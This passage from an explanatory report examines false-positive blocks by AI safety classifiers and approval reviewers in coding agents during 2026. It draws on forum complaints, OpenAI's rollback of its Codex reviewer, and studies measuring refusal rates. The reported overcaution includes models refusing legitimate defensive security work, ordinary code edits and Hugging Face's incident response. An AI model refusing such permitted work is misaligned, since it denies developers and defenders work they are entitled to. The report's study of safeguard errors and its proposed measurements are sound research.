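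Other complaints from the same spring involved simpler edits. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported blocks on requests to change a flag from true to false, reverse the expected result of a test and write "Hello, world!". The user also reported that the same prompt failed more and more often. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone replying on behalf of Cursor said the error came from Anthropic and that Cursor was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". This is better evidence than one user's account because Cursor passes on requests from many customers, but the reply included no numbers.

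### Two failures in July 2026

The July problem with Codex came from its approval reviewer, named Guardian in the software's code. OpenAI released version 0.144.0 on July 9 (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). According to the blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, the release gave the reviewer new instructions, and the reviewer began to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. A push uploads a developer's saved changes to the server that hosts the repository. The post says the reviewer also stopped developers from publishing software packages and replacing credentials.

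A reviewer could mistakenly deny a push to a private repository because it sends confidential code to an outside server. The push is harmless because the server holds the developer's own account, but a reviewer could overlook this.

OpenAI restored the earlier instructions in version 0.144.2, released on July 13. In the release note, as quoted in the blog post, OpenAI described the change as "rolling back a prompting regression", which confirms that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse. The quoted note does not mention pushes or the number of developers affected. Those details come only from the blog post, which also confuses the reviewer with the misuse classifier.

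OpenAI published test results for the reviewer on April 30, about ten weeks before the faulty release. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested it on actions outside the sandbox that OpenAI staff had approved in March. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. It wrongly denied at most 0.9%, since some of the actions it denied may have been dangerous ones that staff should have refused.

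In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and never reach the reviewer. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. After those denials, Codex finds a safer method in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. A developer would barely notice denials at that rate. But these figures apply to one set of instructions, and a new set can quickly make them out of date, as the July release shows.

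The other failure happened during an attack that month, when agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company asked leading AI agents to help with its defence. Saebo and colleagues report that the agents it asked refused critical parts of the work, and that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models running on its own computers.

The account doesn't name the agents that refused, so it is unclear whether the refusals were mistakes or policy. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so a block by its classifiers would be an error. OpenAI lists incident response among the uses of its verified access programme, so it may have restricted some of the work on purpose. Either way, Hugging Face lost the help when it could not wait for an application to go through.

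### Likely causes

Labs rarely explain individual flags, so the causes in the table are mostly guesses by users and bloggers. Two of the tasks come from Codex issues listed on Vaughan's blog. In one, a developer was rewriting the interface of a video-download program that used a file of the developer's own login cookies, and in the other, a developer was reorganising a user interface. The game example comes from a reply in another Cursor forum thread, *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*.

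| Likely cause | Reported task | Date | Basis for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or security-related words | Building a game with words such as "explode" | Undated | Guess in a forum reply |
| Credentials | Rewriting a video downloader that used the developer's own cookies (#19245) | April 2026 | Inference by Vaughan |
| Low-level hardware work | Flashing firmware and setting eFuses (#64405) | By June 3, 2026 | Inference by yurukusa |
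| Security-related command output | Displaying a 17,000-line blocklist during a system audit (#61185) | By June 3, 2026 | Inference by yurukusa |
| Earlier flagged text | Continuing a session after a block (#62071) | By June 3, 2026 | Inference by yurukusa |
| New reviewer instructions | Pushing to a private repository | July 2026 | OpenAI confirmed faulty instructions, but not their effect on pushes |
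| None apparent | Reorganising a user interface (#19533) | April 2026 | None |

Earlier text could plausibly keep a session blocked, because both labs' classifiers can take the conversation into account. If a developer displays a long list of malicious addresses and then types "ok", a classifier that checks the whole conversation may flag it again because of the list, even though the new message is harmless.

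However, a second guide on yurukusa's site, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, says vocabulary did not cause a wave of blocks in June 2026. Those blocks also affected ordinary database edits and a command that lists a repository's working folders. A blocked "hi" at the start of a new session would be much stronger evidence of a software fault or an account problem than one late in a session, where earlier text could explain the block.

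The Codex issues are similarly uncertain. Vaughan also lists a flag during a machine-learning competition (#19594), and *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* adds routine system administration (#19738), government and mobile-network development (#23381) and maintenance of a local repository (#28015). These tasks have little in common, except that they may involve networks, permissions or credentials. The developer's summary may also omit the part of the session that triggered the classifier.

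OpenAI staff replied to the user-interface complaint, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier." They gave a similar answer in another issue, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*. The replies suggest OpenAI took the reports seriously, but they don't identify a cause or confirm a fix.

### Studies of refused security work

Unlike complaints, controlled studies can measure how often a model declines harmless requests, because the researchers know how many requests they made. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, an early attempt from 2024, introduced this measure for cybersecurity as the "false refusal rate" and calculated it using artificial test prompts.

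*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt therefore came from an authorised defender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024, together refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

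The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, 18.9% of those about responding to an incident and none of those about reading logs. The Claude Code complaints include refusals of system hardening, so the study gives those complaints some support, although it tested older models and single questions instead of coding agents.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Requests with these words also tend to concern more sensitive tasks, so the words themselves may not have caused the refusals. To test this, Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a program that used the general meaning of each prompt scored 0.827, while one that used only whether the prompt contained the listed words or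 a claim of permission scored 0.572. The refusals seem to have depended on how closely the whole request resembled harmful ones.

Defenders who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other defenders. When the researchers removed the claims of permission from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of words because the tasks stayed the same.

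The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a sensitive word and a claim of permission, is also its weakest. Judging by the published averages, only about 5% of the prompts contained a sensitive word and only about ten contained both, so a few different answers would have changed the rate considerably. The researchers also detected refusals by matching phrases and counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so the 12.2% figure is higher than the share of outright refusals.

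*SkillShield* (2026) proposes written security rules for coding agents and tests whether such rules make models decline legitimate work, using 731 ordinary software-engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Six models, each working under five existing sets of defences, declined none of the tasks on safety grounds.

With most versions of *SkillShield*'s own rules, the models refused at most 0.68% of the tasks (about five). One version, distilled from records of earlier failures, made the model Qwen3 refuse 16.3%. Rules that named specific dangerous commands caused few mistakes, but rules based on broad warning signs also matched harmless tasks. Codex's July failure may have had a similar cause, but OpenAI has not published enough about the faulty instructions to check.

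Even if a model wrongly refused one ordinary task in 1,000, a test of 731 tasks would have about a 48% chance of finding no refusals. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* independent trials means that the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is about 0.4% here. *SkillShield* also sent each task as a single message, so it did not test models while they ran commands or read pages of output, which is when some of the reported blocks seem to have started.

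Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, come closest to measuring what users of coding agents experience. They ran 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, repeating each task three times at each of three levels of computer security, for 801 trials per model. They used the ordinary public service without verified access. They mainly studied how agents cope with restricted computers, but they also recorded refusals by providers' safeguards, which occurred in 98 trials and affected five models.

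| Model | Trials with a refusal, out of 801 | Trials the refusal ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had similar false positive rates, at about 5% of trials, but Codex and Claude Code handled the flags differently. Codex reconnected and retried after a flag, and work resumed in 25 of Sol's 43 cases. Sol passed 23 of those 25 tasks. Claude Code did not retry, so every refusal ended the trial. A lab can therefore use automatic retries to reduce the harm from false positives without changing its classifier, although retries also give an attacker another attempt.

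A task given to GPT-5.6 Sol could be flagged on one attempt and proceed on an identical one, which may explain why some users struggle to reproduce a block for the company's support staff.

The refusals fell on only 16 of the 89 tasks. The other 73, in fields such as data processing and server configuration, produced none. One task, called "vulnerable-secret", accounted for 18 refusals and set off both companies' safeguards, and another involved attacking a cipher. The labs may have meant to restrict such work, so the 98 interventions can't be treated as a count of mistakes. Another 12 refusals came from a protein-design task with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

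On unrestricted computers, the interventions caused failures in 18 of the five models' 1,335 trials, or 1.3%. Fable 5 had a low count, but in 27.6% of its trials, its safeguards passed at least one request to Opus 4.8. Davidovich and colleagues did not judge how many of those transfers were mistakes. A user who counted only error messages would have noticed seven of the more than 200 affected trials.

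*CyberDualEval*'s results differ from those of these studies mainly because its tasks are all security work. Most of the closed models refused many of its safe requests. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. They solved 62 to 68% of the safe tasks whose results the researchers could check, but also 59 to 64% of the risky ones, so Hugging Face's alternative would have helped an attacker just as readily.

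### What complaints cannot show

Public complaints don't include the number of sessions in which a mistake could have happened, so they can't give an error rate. According to yurukusa, the technology news site The Register counted two or three reports a month of Claude Code's policy blocks in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026. If every affected user complained, 30 reports would be a serious problem in 10,000 sessions but a negligible one in 100 million.

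Most developers who encounter a false positive probably don't report it. They may switch models or start again, and those with confidential code can't post the session in public. Claude Code users had asked for a private way to report false positives (#64287). In February, some Codex users may not have known that a different model was answering them. But a news story can prompt many people to report the same fault, and a growing product will receive more complaints even if its error rate falls.

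The counts also mix different safeguards. SC Media links the April increase to a new classifier in Opus 4.7, but its examples include Russian-language prompts and structural biology as well as material for a cybersecurity course. They also include approved users whose exemptions did not work through the API, an access control failure that improving the classifier would not fix.

Readers also cannot always check whether a complaint is honest or complete. An attacker could describe a blocked intrusion as work on their own server, and a sincere developer could leave out an alarming command that the agent ran without their knowledge. Complaints are still useful for finding new kinds of failure. If forty people independently report blocks on firmware work, the lab can test for that problem, although the reports don't show how common it is.

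### Figures that would make the error rate checkable

OpenAI's public estimate is that its API checks will affect "only a small portion of traffic", and OpenAI gives no percentage. Two figures would let outsiders calculate a false positive rate: the share of all sessions that the safeguards flag, and the share of those flags that reviewers find mistaken. If misuse is rare, then approximately:

false positive rate = share of sessions flagged × share of flags that are mistaken

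If a lab flagged 0.5% of sessions and reviewers found that 80% of a random sample of those flags were mistaken, the false positive rate would be about 0.4%. The sample has to be random, because people with legitimate work are more likely to appeal than attackers, so a sample of appealed flags would overstate the rate.

A useful report would also include:

- the number of sessions and requests monitored, for each product and model
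- separate counts of refusals, delays, changes of model and account restrictions
- separate results for misuse classifiers and approval reviewers, with deliberate policy blocks counted apart from mistakes
- error rates for groups such as web developers, system administrators, hardware engineers and security staff
- the number of users who reported a mistake, how many reports the lab upheld and how long it took to restore their access
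- the share of known attacks that the same safeguards caught, since a lab could eliminate false positives by switching them off

Sessions and requests need separate counts because one mistake can block every later message. If a classifier wrongly flags a developer's audit and then rejects ten short replies, it has blocked 11 requests but ruined one session. An average across all users can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a tenth of users had an error rate of 5% and the rest had none, the average would be 0.5%.

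The policy has to be specific enough for a reviewer to tell a mistake from an intended block. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging requests by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm it could do, how much it would help a defender, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. Reviewers could still disagree about the scores, but a lab that published them for a set of examples would let outsiders see whether a firmware task broke a rule or was blocked by mistake.

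Labs have good reasons not to publish users' conversations or the exact signals that trigger a flag, but an outside auditor could check a random sample of conversations in confidence. Before each release, labs could also run a public set of harmless tasks, including long sessions with firmware tools, audit logs and private repositories, and publish the results. Attackers would learn little from a list of routine tasks. Davidovich and colleagues released their test software, so outsiders can already do part of this work without a lab's cooperation.

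OpenAI already monitors several relevant measures for Codex's approval reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues list approval and rejection rates, added delay, cases in which users overrule the reviewer, and the commands it flags most often. Dated figures for each version would have shown how many actions the July release wrongly denied and whether the rollback fixed the problem.
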